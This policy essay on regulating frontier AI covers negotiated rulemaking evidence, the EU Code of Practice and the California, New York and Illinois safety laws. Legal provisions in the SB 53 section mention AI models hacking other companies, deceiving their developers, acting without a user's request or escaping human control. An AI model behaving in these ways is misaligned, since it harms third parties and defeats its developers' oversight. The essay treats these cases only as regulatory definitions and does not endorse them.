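The agency's promise to use the consensus may also be unenforceable. In 1996, student loan servicers argued in a federal appeals court that the Department of Education had broken a promise to follow its committee's consensus. Judge Richard Posner ruled against them, writing that such a promise would be "an abdication of regulatory authority to the regulated". A lab that made concessions in return for a particular clause might therefore be unable to hold the agency to it.

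### Does negotiation save time or prevent lawsuits?

Supporters of the 1990 act expected negotiation to do both. They could later cite a study by Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong in which four negotiated EPA rules took an average of 778 days, compared with 1,108 for the agency's more substantial rules in general. But Coglianese looked at all twelve negotiated rules EPA had finished and found a much smaller time advantage.

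| EPA rules | Average days | Median days |
|---|---|---|
| Four negotiated rules in the earlier study | 778 | 868 |
| All 12 finished negotiated rules | 1,013 | 777 |
| The same 12 plus three unfinished ones | 1,129 | 1,104 |
| Substantial EPA rules in the earlier study | 1,108 | 872 |

Coglianese assumed that EPA had completed the three unfinished rules at the end of 1996, which favoured negotiation because all three were still pending. His method also favoured negotiation by counting from the date EPA announced that it would negotiate, while the earlier study counted from the date a rule entered the agency's internal tracking system. For the four rules in both studies, his figure was about four months shorter. Adding four months to all twelve finished rules would remove the remaining time saving, whether one uses the average or the median.

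Negotiation also takes a lot of staff time. EPA managers reported spending far more time on a negotiated rule than they normally spend on a single rule. An ordinary rule may take just as long to finish because it sits untouched while officials work on something else.

The argument that negotiating rules reduces lawsuits rested partly on a mistaken figure. Members of Congress and officials often repeated that 80% of EPA's rules ended up in court, but Coglianese found no analysis supporting that number. He counted court filings and found that 26% of the rules issued from 1987 to 1991 were challenged, as were 35% of significant rules issued under two major environmental laws between 1980 and 1991. Opponents had challenged six of EPA's twelve negotiated rules, or 50%.

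Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If negotiated rules faced the same 35% risk as other significant rules, chance would produce six or more challenges about a fifth of the time. But the result is hard to reconcile with the promise that negotiation would nearly eliminate lawsuits.

Some of the companies and groups that sued had been on the committee. An asbestos industry association signed a limited agreement on making schools safe, then challenged the rule. In talks on leaks from chemical equipment, an EPA official realised that the industry was overlooking a problem with compressors. The industry later noticed the problem and raised it in a lawsuit, and EPA changed the rule. Officials negotiating with AI labs should probably point out such an oversight, even if staying quiet would get them a stricter text at first.

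Other challengers had not taken part in the negotiations. Furniture makers, coating suppliers and environmental groups negotiated a rule on wood coatings and agreed to list certain chemicals as "of potential concern". Three chemical trade associations from outside the talks sued over the list. With an AI audit rule, the outsiders might be cloud providers, or companies that depend on a frontier model for their products and would suffer if an audit delayed the model.

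Harter disputed almost all of this. Freeman and Langbein report that he accused Coglianese of using the wrong start and end dates and of counting an abandoned negotiation as a completed one. With those errors corrected, Harter said, negotiated rules took about 32% less time. He also argued that none of the rules challenged in court had matched the committee's consensus, so the lawsuits must have been about later changes or other parts of the rule. He thought negotiated rules were better, too.

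Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, rejected each of these criticisms, replying that Harter had disregarded basic standards of empirical research and had no credible evidence that negotiated rules were better. The dispute over how long negotiated rules take is hard to settle because, with only twelve rules, a few slow ones can greatly change the average.

Harter is partly right about lawsuits. A water industry association that had been on one committee sued over a monitoring procedure that it said EPA had added after the proposal. An agency may well avoid this kind of challenge by keeping to the agreed text. But the chemical associations sued over a list that the wood-coatings committee had agreed on, and keeping to the agreed text can't prevent that kind of suit.

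### Why participants liked it anyway

Freeman and Langbein thought time and lawsuits were the wrong tests. They used two rounds of interviews by Kerwin and Laura Langbein, the first with 101 people involved in eight negotiated EPA rules and the second with about 50 involved in six ordinary ones. The researchers matched the two sets of rules for subject, complexity and depth of disagreement, and asked both groups the same questions.

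The biggest difference was in learning. Nearly 20% of participants in ordinary rulemaking said they had learned nothing new, while nobody in a negotiation said so. In the negotiations, 62% had learned about technical matters, the issue itself or other parties' positions, compared with 17% in ordinary rulemaking. They most often named other participants as the source.

People who had negotiated were also more satisfied with the final rule, even after the researchers controlled for the type of rule, its economic effect on the person's organisation and the kind of organisation. Freeman and Langbein call this a legitimacy benefit, but they define legitimacy as how acceptable the rule is to those who helped develop it, so a rule could score well even if the wider public hated it.

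The interviews also leaned towards successful negotiations. As Coglianese points out, only six of the 101 interviewees came from a failed negotiation, and the researchers dropped the troubled farmworker rule because they struggled to find participants. Still, the researchers found roughly equal litigation rates for negotiated and ordinary rules, so their work doesn't contradict Coglianese's on that point.

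Both sides can be right because they measured different things. Satisfaction depends on the people who negotiated the rule, but anyone with legal standing can sue, and even a satisfied negotiator may go to court over one clause. Under several environmental laws, a company has only a few months to challenge a rule, so it may file just to protect its position while it keeps talking to the agency. Of the cases challenging EPA rules that reached the federal appeals court in Washington between 1979 and 1990, the judges decided only 29% after full argument, and the parties voluntarily dropped almost half.

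Participants may also value what they learn from negotiating, even if it doesn't produce a rule any sooner. For AI, this learning is the best reason to negotiate. Officials need to learn how labs run their tests and where an auditor's work could expose secrets, and labs need to learn which evidence independent researchers would find convincing. An agency that already knows these things, or that needs a rule within months, has much less to gain from negotiating.

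### Europe's Code of Practice

Companies can refuse to sign the Code of Practice, but they still have to show the European AI Office in another way that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act.

The AI Office invited people to take part in July 2024 and held the first full meeting that September. Nearly 1,000 participants signed up, including developers, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. One working group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to assess systemic risk (the act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models), how to reduce it by technical means and how companies should manage it internally. Thirteen independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the text, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

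Unlike an American committee, the European groups did not need consensus. The chairs read the comments and decided what to change, so no participant had a veto. The developers' main leverage was that they could refuse to sign.

| Date | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| November 14, 2024 | First draft | Outlines the measures |
| December 19, 2024 | Second draft | Adds much more detail |
| March 11, 2025 | Third draft | Simplifies the structure and makes assessment of some risks optional |
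| July 10, 2025 | Final code | Cuts the safety commitments from 16 to 10, partly by merging them, and widens the search for risks again |

The timetable favoured organisations with staff to spare. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the comment period for the second included the Christmas holidays.

The most disputed change was to the list of risks developers had to assess. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination, but the third draft made it optional. The compulsory list then had four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act protested. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the process because it thought the draft neglected threats to reliable information. The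 final code kept the four compulsory risks but told developers to consider other possible harms, including harm to fundamental rights, when looking for further systemic risks.

The code goes further on audits than California or New York. It calls for independent evaluators to test the most capable models, in addition to the developer's own tests. A developer can skip this step if the model is as safe as one that has already passed, or if the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception reflects a shortage of evaluators, but it also gives companies a reason not to look very hard, so the AI Office would have to check how they searched.

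When the European Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed the whole code. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, but no leading Chinese developer. Several were small firms that train no frontier models, so which companies signed matters more than how many.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta therefore had to find its own way to show that it complied with all of its duties, and xAI had to do the same for transparency and copyright.

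Although xAI strongly disliked other parts of the code, it still signed the safety chapter, which it could do only because the final version came in three separate chapters. If the Commission had required companies to accept everything or nothing, it might have lost xAI's signature. The drawback is that other companies could also have signed only the chapters they liked, although few did.

The companies that signed weren't necessarily enthusiastic. Google warned that the act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe. A week before the code came out, Mistral's chief executive had joined other business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in parts of the act. Both companies signed anyway, probably because the Commission had promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. This limited kind of consent is what matters for keeping a rule in place.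 The refusals did little damage because the underlying duties were already law, though the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

### Did developers capture the code?

Regulatory capture happens when a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. Negotiation makes this easier because officials spend months with companies that have money and expertise, while the people a weak rule would endanger are mostly absent.

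Developers did get special access in Europe. In each round of drafting, the AI Office invited them to separate workshops with the chairs, as well as the meetings open to all participants. It explained that they were the main companies the code would apply to, and promised to share minutes with the other participants. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that this gave large technology companies a privileged role. Most other participants had to rely on written comments and crowded online meetings.

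The workshops let developers explain which measures they couldn't carry out and learn which objections the chairs took seriously. Some later changes suited developers, especially the shorter list of compulsory risks, but that doesn't prove the workshops caused them. The chairs also had to stay within the AI Act, and some risks that campaigners wanted on the list are hard to measure in a model before anyone uses it. Meta's refusal suggests that the industry didn't get everything it wanted, although a company can complain about a text it has already weakened.

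In the American interviews reported by Freeman and Langbein, 48% of participants in negotiated rulemaking thought some party had disproportionate influence, compared with 44% in ordinary rulemaking. To participants, then, negotiation looked no worse than the usual process. But it strained the smaller groups. Environmental organisations put about half their available resources into a negotiation, compared with an average of 26% for all participants. Big businesses spent an average of $432,000 on research and information alone. And 41% of environmental representatives felt they had little or no influence on the proposed rule, compared with 8% of general business representatives. The gap was similar in ordinary rulemaking.

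Businesses left out of a negotiation can often protect themselves afterwards. The chemical associations that were not included in the wood-coatings talks noticed what the rule would cost them and hired lawyers. People at risk from a weak AI audit may not know that the rule concerns them until an audit misses something, so an agency has to build protection for them into the negotiation.

Publishing drafts helps most near the end of negotiations, when companies have the greatest reason to press for exceptions. In Europe, the chairs published three drafts of the code, but none in the four months before the final version. An agency negotiating an audit rule should publish the near-final text, explain each important change and allow at least 30 days for comments. It should also release a summary of every private meeting within a week, so that others can answer a developer's claims while the text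 can still change.

Public-interest representatives need funding as well as seats. The U.S. Code already lets agencies pay members who can't afford to take part, and 13% of the EPA participants said they had received financial help. For an AI committee, the money should cover a technical adviser who can work on the rule full time. That adviser also needs to see the same confidential test results as the developers' staff, under the same duty of secrecy. Otherwise the public's representatives would have to rely on the labs' account of what an audit can reveal.

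The strongest protection is a default rule that takes effect if the talks fail, as the agenda-setter model shows. Suppose a lab wants an audit rule with a strictness of 2, a safety group wants an 8, and both have to agree. If failed talks would leave no rule, a strictness of 0, the lab will accept nothing above 4. If the agency would instead impose a 6, the lab will accept a 6, and the safety group will accept nothing lower.

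So if the two sides negotiate only over how strict the rule is, they can agree only on the default. But both can gain by trading across issues. For instance, the lab might give auditors deeper access to its model in return for stricter secrecy, and both sides might prefer that deal to the default. The default therefore mostly determines how strict the rule will be, while negotiation can find a cheaper or more workable way to reach that level of strictness.

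Europe had such a default. The Commission could write common rules itself if the code wasn't ready in time or the AI Office judged it inadequate. An American agency can also write its own proposal when a committee fails, but labs that expect friendly officials may be happy to let it fail. Congress could address this by writing both the talks and the default into an audit bill. It has already required negotiation in at least a dozen laws, as Coglianese notes.

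For an audit rule, the agency should publish the full default text on the day it announces the committee, then give the members six months to agree. The members could define consensus as agreement by all but two of them, so that a single lab or advocacy group can't block a deal. If they miss the deadline, the agency releases the default for public comment the next day. Six months is short by EPA's standards, but it is realistic if the committee only has to settle how audits work and the agency sets the safety thresholds itself.

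## Turn a defeated bill into one that passes

Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, after months of negotiation. Exactly a year later he signed its successor, SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, got a law by giving up most of what had made the first one strict. New York and Illinois then largely copied SB 53. The three states are an early test of whether a weak law leads to stronger ones.

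### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, developers would have had to secure it against theft, publish a safety plan and be able to shut it down promptly. Before releasing it, they would have had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

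The bill's most important requirement was that developers take reasonable care. A developer could follow its own safety plan perfectly and still break the law if the plan was careless. A court would consider how good the plan was and how it compared with other developers' plans, but neither would decide the case.

Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve changes to the computing threshold. Cloud companies would have to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

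Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that safety rules for frontier models should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive talent out of California. Meta, which releases the weights of some models, worried about being held liable for what others did with them. Prominent Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill would hurt open-source developers and university research. Eight of California's Democratic members of Congress asked Newsom to veto it, and Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the Chamber of Commerce did too.

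The bill had support inside the labs and in the state Senate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) opens with a letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who described the risks as serious. It also records that the Senate passed an early version 32 to 1.

Wiener made large concessions in August 2024, many of them at Anthropic's request. He replaced a planned regulatory division with the smaller board and removed criminal penalties for lying in safety certifications. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The state could collect fines only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, though it could still ask a court to order a developer to comply.

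Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk also cautiously supported it. The other large labs didn't change their positions. The Senate approved the final text 30 to 9, but Newsom could still veto it, and Wiener had made his concessions to Anthropic rather than to him. By the time Newsom decided, the legislature had finished its two-year session, so he could not send the text back for changes.

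### Read the veto message as a list of conditions

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill judged models by their size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

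He rejected two other common arguments against the bill, writing that California should not wait for a catastrophe and that it might be right to act without Congress.

SB 53 meets only some of these conditions. It still defines frontier models by computing power and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with high revenues, so it does nothing new about small, dangerous models. Its duties are also the same whether a model helps run a power grid or writes recipes. If those objections had been decisive, Newsom should have vetoed SB 53 too.

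He may have wanted to avoid a fight with some of the state's largest companies and chosen reasons that sounded better. A more generous explanation is that a crude threshold matters less when the duties are light. If the state wrongly includes a harmless model, a duty to publish a report does little harm, but a ban on releasing the model could do a lot. Either way, a sponsor who answered the message point by point might have written a complicated bill about small models and high-risk uses and lost again.

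It would have been more useful to ask Governor Newsom's staff which duties he would sign into law if every factual objection were resolved. His request for evidence was different, because he had said what would satisfy him and had begun to arrange it himself.

### The expert report and the new draft

When he announced the veto, Newsom said he was working with Li and other researchers on a better approach. Li, who had criticised SB 1047, led the working group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. They published a draft in March 2025, took comments and finished *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June.

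The report called its approach "trust but verify". Developers know much more about their models than anyone else, so a government has to rely on what they disclose. But tobacco and oil companies had evidence that their products were harmful and misled the public about the harm, so outsiders also need ways to check what developers say. The report favoured published safety practices, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party evaluation, but it did not endorse a bill.

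Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the report appeared, with two of the least disputed parts of SB 1047, protection for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Once the report was out, he added requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents. The summer version would also have required annual audits from 2030.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* dates the final amendments to September 5 and lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The amended bill no longer required audits. Before that cut, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch."

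Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not, and asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had made similar commitments to the federal government or the European Union. OpenAI got a small part of what it asked for, since California may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own. After the signing, OpenAI welcomed the link to federal rules and Meta called the law a positive step. Google didn't publicly endorse the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a trade association, still opposed it.

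### What Wiener kept and what he gave up

The table compares the text that Newsom vetoed with the text he signed.

| Provision | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train, and some fine-tuned versions | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties fall only on developers with revenues above $500 million | Kept in part |
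| Testing and release | Test each model before release; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise the risk assessments | Release ban dropped |
| Shutdown | Developers and cloud companies must be able to shut models down | None | Dropped |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None; developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Dropped |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; the state can seek damages | No general duty of care; civil penalties only | Dropped |
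| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including theft of model weights | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger; theft counts only if someone is hurt | Kept but weakened |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, and contractors and advisers who work on critical risks | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Kept but narrowed |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, if there is harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm | Cut but easier to use |
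| Risks from internal use | Covered by the general safety duties | Regular summaries to the state's emergency office | New report added |

Some published summaries of SB 53 are unreliable. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* puts the maximum fine for repeated violations at $10 million and says that the authorities disclose reported incidents to the public. The enacted law caps fines at $1 million per violation and exempts individual incident reports from the state's public records law.

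SB 1047 would have capped the fine for a first violation at about $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, and at $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion. SB 53 sets the same maximum for both, equal to 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to its heavier duties.

SB 1047 might have punished a disaster severely, but the state could have collected its fines only once something had gone badly wrong or was about to. Under SB 53, the state can fine a lab for failing to publish a report, misleading the public or breaking its own safety plan, even if nobody is harmed, so it can act on smaller failures long before a disaster.

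### New York passes a strong bill and replaces it

New York's legislature started with a bill closer to SB 1047. The RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). It also used SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold. The bill passed the Senate 58 to 1 and the Assembly 119 to 22, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*.

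Those majorities were large enough to override a veto. But legislators who vote for a bill won't necessarily vote to override a governor of their own party, and overrides are rare in New York. Governor Hochul therefore had a lot of leverage.

New York governors often sign a bill in return for a promise that the legislature will amend it in its next session. Newsom had no comparable option in September 2024. The practice saved the RAISE Act from a possible veto, but the legislature then repealed the article it had passed and replaced it with one that kept little of the original text.

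Much of the new article came from California's SB 53. Both laws even contain the clause "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". In SB 53 it follows the word "but", as a warning that transparency isn't enough. New York's drafters changed "but" to "and", which removes the warning.

The final law omits the ban on deploying dangerous models and the original fines. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the law also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protection included in earlier drafts.

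New York added to the California model in several ways, including a shorter reporting deadline and higher fines for repeat violations. According to BillTrack50, large developers must also file disclosure statements and help pay for running the system. The state financial regulator's new powers may matter more, because they let it add detail to the rules without new legislation.

### Illinois brings back the audit

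In May 2026, Illinois legislators passed SB 315 by 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to AnIntent, which cites NBC News. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. The law repeats most of SB 53 and adds the annual independent audit requirement that had failed to pass in California and New York.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The auditor and developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted safety documents. The developer can make the auditor read them on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30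 days of receiving it.

The legislature delayed the audits to give the profession time to grow, leaving about a year and a half to prepare, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The same article says most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but under the enacted text the duty to publish and follow a safety framework also starts in 2028. That delay makes little practical difference, since the labs already have to publish frameworks in California.

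Illinois's audit is narrower than the one in California's SB 1047. California's auditors would have checked whether a developer had met all its safety duties, including reasonable care, and the attorney general could have read the full report. Illinois's auditors will mainly check whether a lab has followed its own plan, and the act guarantees officials only a redacted copy of the report. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, likewise describes the audits as confirming compliance with the companies' own standards.

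A rival bill in Illinois would have been much more lenient toward developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would have let a developer meet its duties by agreeing to European safety requirements or signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency, which is close to what OpenAI had requested in California. The bill would also have protected a developer from liability for critical harms if it had published its safety documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

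SB 315 became less generous to developers in at least one respect before it passed. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 19, would not have counted the company that first trained a model as the developer of a version that an unrelated company had modified. The enacted text omits this exemption, so companies that release open models lost an explicit protection.

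### Are the laws getting stricter?

| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
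| Registration and fees | No | Yes | Yes |

Each state added something to the law it copied, so the rules seem to be tightening step by step. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the latest change as a shift from transparency to verification. Illinois also made its audit harder to avoid, because a lab can follow a federal rule instead of the state law only if the federal rule requires audits at least roughly as strict.

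Illinois's whistleblower protection is a smaller addition than it looks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents it as stronger than California's because it requires an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors, but California's SB 53 already requires all of these. Unlike the Illinois act, SB 53 also gives employees an easier standard of proof and lets courts award their legal fees.

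Alternatively, the states may be converging on what developers will accept. Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, while trade groups warned about liability, unclear standards and the effect on open-source work. If the two labs supported the bill, its audit requirement can't go far beyond what they would tolerate.

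Both descriptions are partly right, because what labs accept has changed. Legislators dropped audits from SB 53 in September 2025, but two leading labs backed audits in Illinois the following spring. The states have become stricter about proof, but not about how safe a model must be. None of the three laws restores the duty of reasonable care or the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A bill that let someone outside the company judge its safeguards inadequate would be a real test of whether states are tightening the rules.

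### Why did SB 53 succeed?

Wiener's cuts made SB 53 more acceptable to the governor and the labs, but they gained him no votes in the Senate. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8, almost the same as SB 1047's 30 to 9. New York's governor, Hochul, also signed only after legislators had agreed to remove the strictest duties. Illinois is the exception, because a stricter law passed there almost unanimously.

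The expert report gave Newsom a reason to change his position without admitting that he had been wrong, because experts he had chosen had supplied the evidence he asked for. The legislature praised the group's principles in SB 53's findings, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says that the law adopts key elements of the report. But the experts also favoured outside evaluation, so their report can't explain why the audit requirement disappeared. The report probably affected Newsom's willingness to sign a bill more than it affected the bill's contents.

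Developers also had less reason to fight SB 53 because more of them already had detailed safety frameworks. Only some labs had them when legislators debated SB 1047. By September 2025, the California Legislature could write in SB 53 that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice.

In California, this explanation is hard to separate from the bill's weaker content, because both changed at once. But OpenAI later supported an Illinois law that demands more than SB 53, the California bill it had declined to endorse. That suggests the company's interests had changed, or at least its view of the politics. It might also have preferred a state law it could influence to something harsher.

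The threat of federal preemption is the hardest explanation to test. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* notes that the RAISE Act passed while Congress was considering whether to block state AI laws. The threat gave states a reason to copy one another, since matching laws weaken the complaint that companies face fifty different sets of rules. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) describes SB 315 as part of a push for a national framework led by the states. According to Dougherty (2026), legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market.

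But the same threat could have encouraged labs to fight state bills and wait for Congress. It could explain either behaviour, so the fact that similar laws passed is weak evidence that the threat was the cause. The cuts best explain why the governors of California and New York signed, and the labs' changed interests best explain the outcome in Illinois.

### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its first public test came within weeks. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and treated it as having high cybersecurity capability under its own safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that at that level the framework required extra safeguards in case the model acted against OpenAI's wishes, and that OpenAI had not applied them. If so, OpenAI had broken SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework.

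OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It thought the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it did not think this model had that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

Disputes like this are likely under a law that lets each company write the rule it must follow. A precise promise is easy to enforce, so a cautious lawyer will advise the company to make a vague one. SB 53 limits the vagueness by listing the subjects a framework must cover, but it sets no standard for how specific the framework must be. A legislature could fix this by adding one line from SB 1047, which required safety plans to be detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed them.

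SB 53 also gives the state only a few grounds for suing a lab over a hacking incident. If a model hacks another company and injures nobody, the hack counts as a critical safety incident only if the damage is catastrophic, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. If the hack isn't a critical safety incident, the state would have to show that the developer broke its framework or made a false statement about it.

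SB 1047's definition would have been easier to meet because it included any incident in which a model acted without a user's request and demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well the labs have complied, because the incident reports are confidential. The first official figures are due on January 1, 2027, when the state's emergency office must publish anonymised information on incidents and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. A low incident count could mean that few serious incidents occurred, or that the definition excludes most of them.

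### Was the compromise worth it?

Wiener's defenders can point out that after the veto, California had no binding safety rules for frontier models. Michigan Public (2024) quotes his complaint that companies faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". A year later, his new law turned the companies' voluntary plans into duties that the attorney general could enforce. It also set up a way for the state to receive reports and gave lab employees a legal right to warn the state. Illinois added audits to the same structure less than ten months later.

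SB 53 may also have kept more of SB 1047 than the table suggests. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the commentator thezvi replied to the governor that the vetoed bill's safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. SB 53 requires all three, but it dropped the part of SB 1047 under which a bad policy could itself break the law.

Critics can answer that industry got almost everything it wanted. The labs avoided the release ban, the shutdown duty, the audit and the risk of paying damages under the new law, and they can still rewrite their frameworks. The best evidence for this view is New York, where California's law became an argument against a stricter bill that both chambers had already passed, and the California text replaced it.

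Hochul might have demanded similar cuts or vetoed the bill even without SB 53, so the cuts can't be blamed entirely on the California law. But that law gave her a finished text to ask for, which one of the largest labs had endorsed.

A sponsor should accept a modest bill unless holding out for a strict one has a higher expected value. Suppose, for illustration, that a strict law is worth 100 and a modest one, which is certain to pass, is worth 30. If accepting the modest bill ended all hope of a stricter law, the sponsor should hold out only if the strict bill had more than a 30% chance of passing. If the modest law had a 20% chance of later growing into the strict one, it would be worth 30 + 0.2 × 70, or 44, and the strict bill would need more than a 44% chance. A sponsor whose bill has just been vetoed will rarely have odds that good.

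The calculation changes if the modest bill blocks other laws. SB 53 stops California's cities and counties from passing their own rules, which matters little because they were unlikely to regulate frontier labs. A clause that also stopped other states from passing rules would have ruled out Illinois's audits, and the sponsor would have to subtract that loss from the 44.

Before accepting, a sponsor should therefore check whether the bill creates at least one enforceable duty, whether it produces information that could justify the next bill, and whether it leaves other legislatures free to go further. SB 53 meets the first and third conditions but is weaker on the second, because its narrow definition of an incident may exclude the evidence that a stricter law would need. Wiener might have done better to use his remaining leverage on a broader definition than on an audit that would not have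 begun until 2030.

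## Phase the duties in and let them tighten

A modest law is worth more to its supporters if it makes a stricter one easier to pass. Climate researchers have studied how this happens, because governments that want a high carbon price have rarely been able to start with one. This research can help a bill's sponsor choose the first duty. But a schedule that tightens over several years gives opponents several chances to stop it.

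### How climate rules became stricter

Many economists think the cheapest way to cut emissions is to charge for them, through a carbon tax or tradable permits. In *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017) observed that leaders such as California and the European Union mostly supported clean technology before they put a direct price on carbon. The early support created businesses that gained from climate policy, and it made cutting emissions cheaper.

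*Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) turned this observation into a method. A sponsor identifies what blocks the stricter rule today, then picks a first measure that weakens that barrier. The paper describes four kinds of barrier: high costs, groups that profit from the status quo, weak or distrusted institutions, and competition from places with looser rules. The working paper behind it, *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle and colleagues, 2017), warns that easing one barrier can make another worse. For example, a subsidy may win over an industry but cost so much that taxpayers turn against it.

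California shows how a first measure can create supporters. In 2002 the state required its large utilities to get 20% of their electricity from renewable sources by 2017, which gave investors a reason to build wind and solar companies. In 2006 it passed a law limiting total emissions, and oil refiners paid for a 2010 ballot measure to suspend that law. Clean-energy investors helped fund the opposing campaign, which outspent the refiners, and about 62% of voters rejected the measure. California's carbon market began in 2013. The agency that ran it had been regulating car exhaust since the 1960s, so it already had experienced staff.

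Germany did more to reduce costs. From 2000 it guaranteed owners of solar panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years. German demand helped manufacturers, many of them in China, expand and make panels much cheaper. Households paid for the guarantee through a surcharge on their electricity bills, which had passed six cents per kilowatt-hour by 2014.

Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step*, a post by the law professor Eric Biber, accepts such costs as necessary to get started. Biber would concentrate subsidies on a few sectors, because money spread thinly gives nobody enough reason to defend the policy. But he expects governments to change course later, since subsidies cost more as the industry grows and the early benefits often go to richer people.

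A single rule can also tighten over time. Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle (2020), in *Starting low, reaching high?*, studied the EU's carbon market, which began in 2005 with national caps and almost entirely free permits. Governments handed out too many, and the price fell nearly to zero in 2007. But companies had to report verified emissions, so the European Commission could see how generous the caps were and demand lower ones. Since 2013 there has been one EU-wide cap, and most power companies have had to buy their permits. Leipprand and her colleagues concluded that compensation for reluctant parties, cost controls and learning all helped. They relied on documents and interviews with 19 experts, although many of the experts were German.

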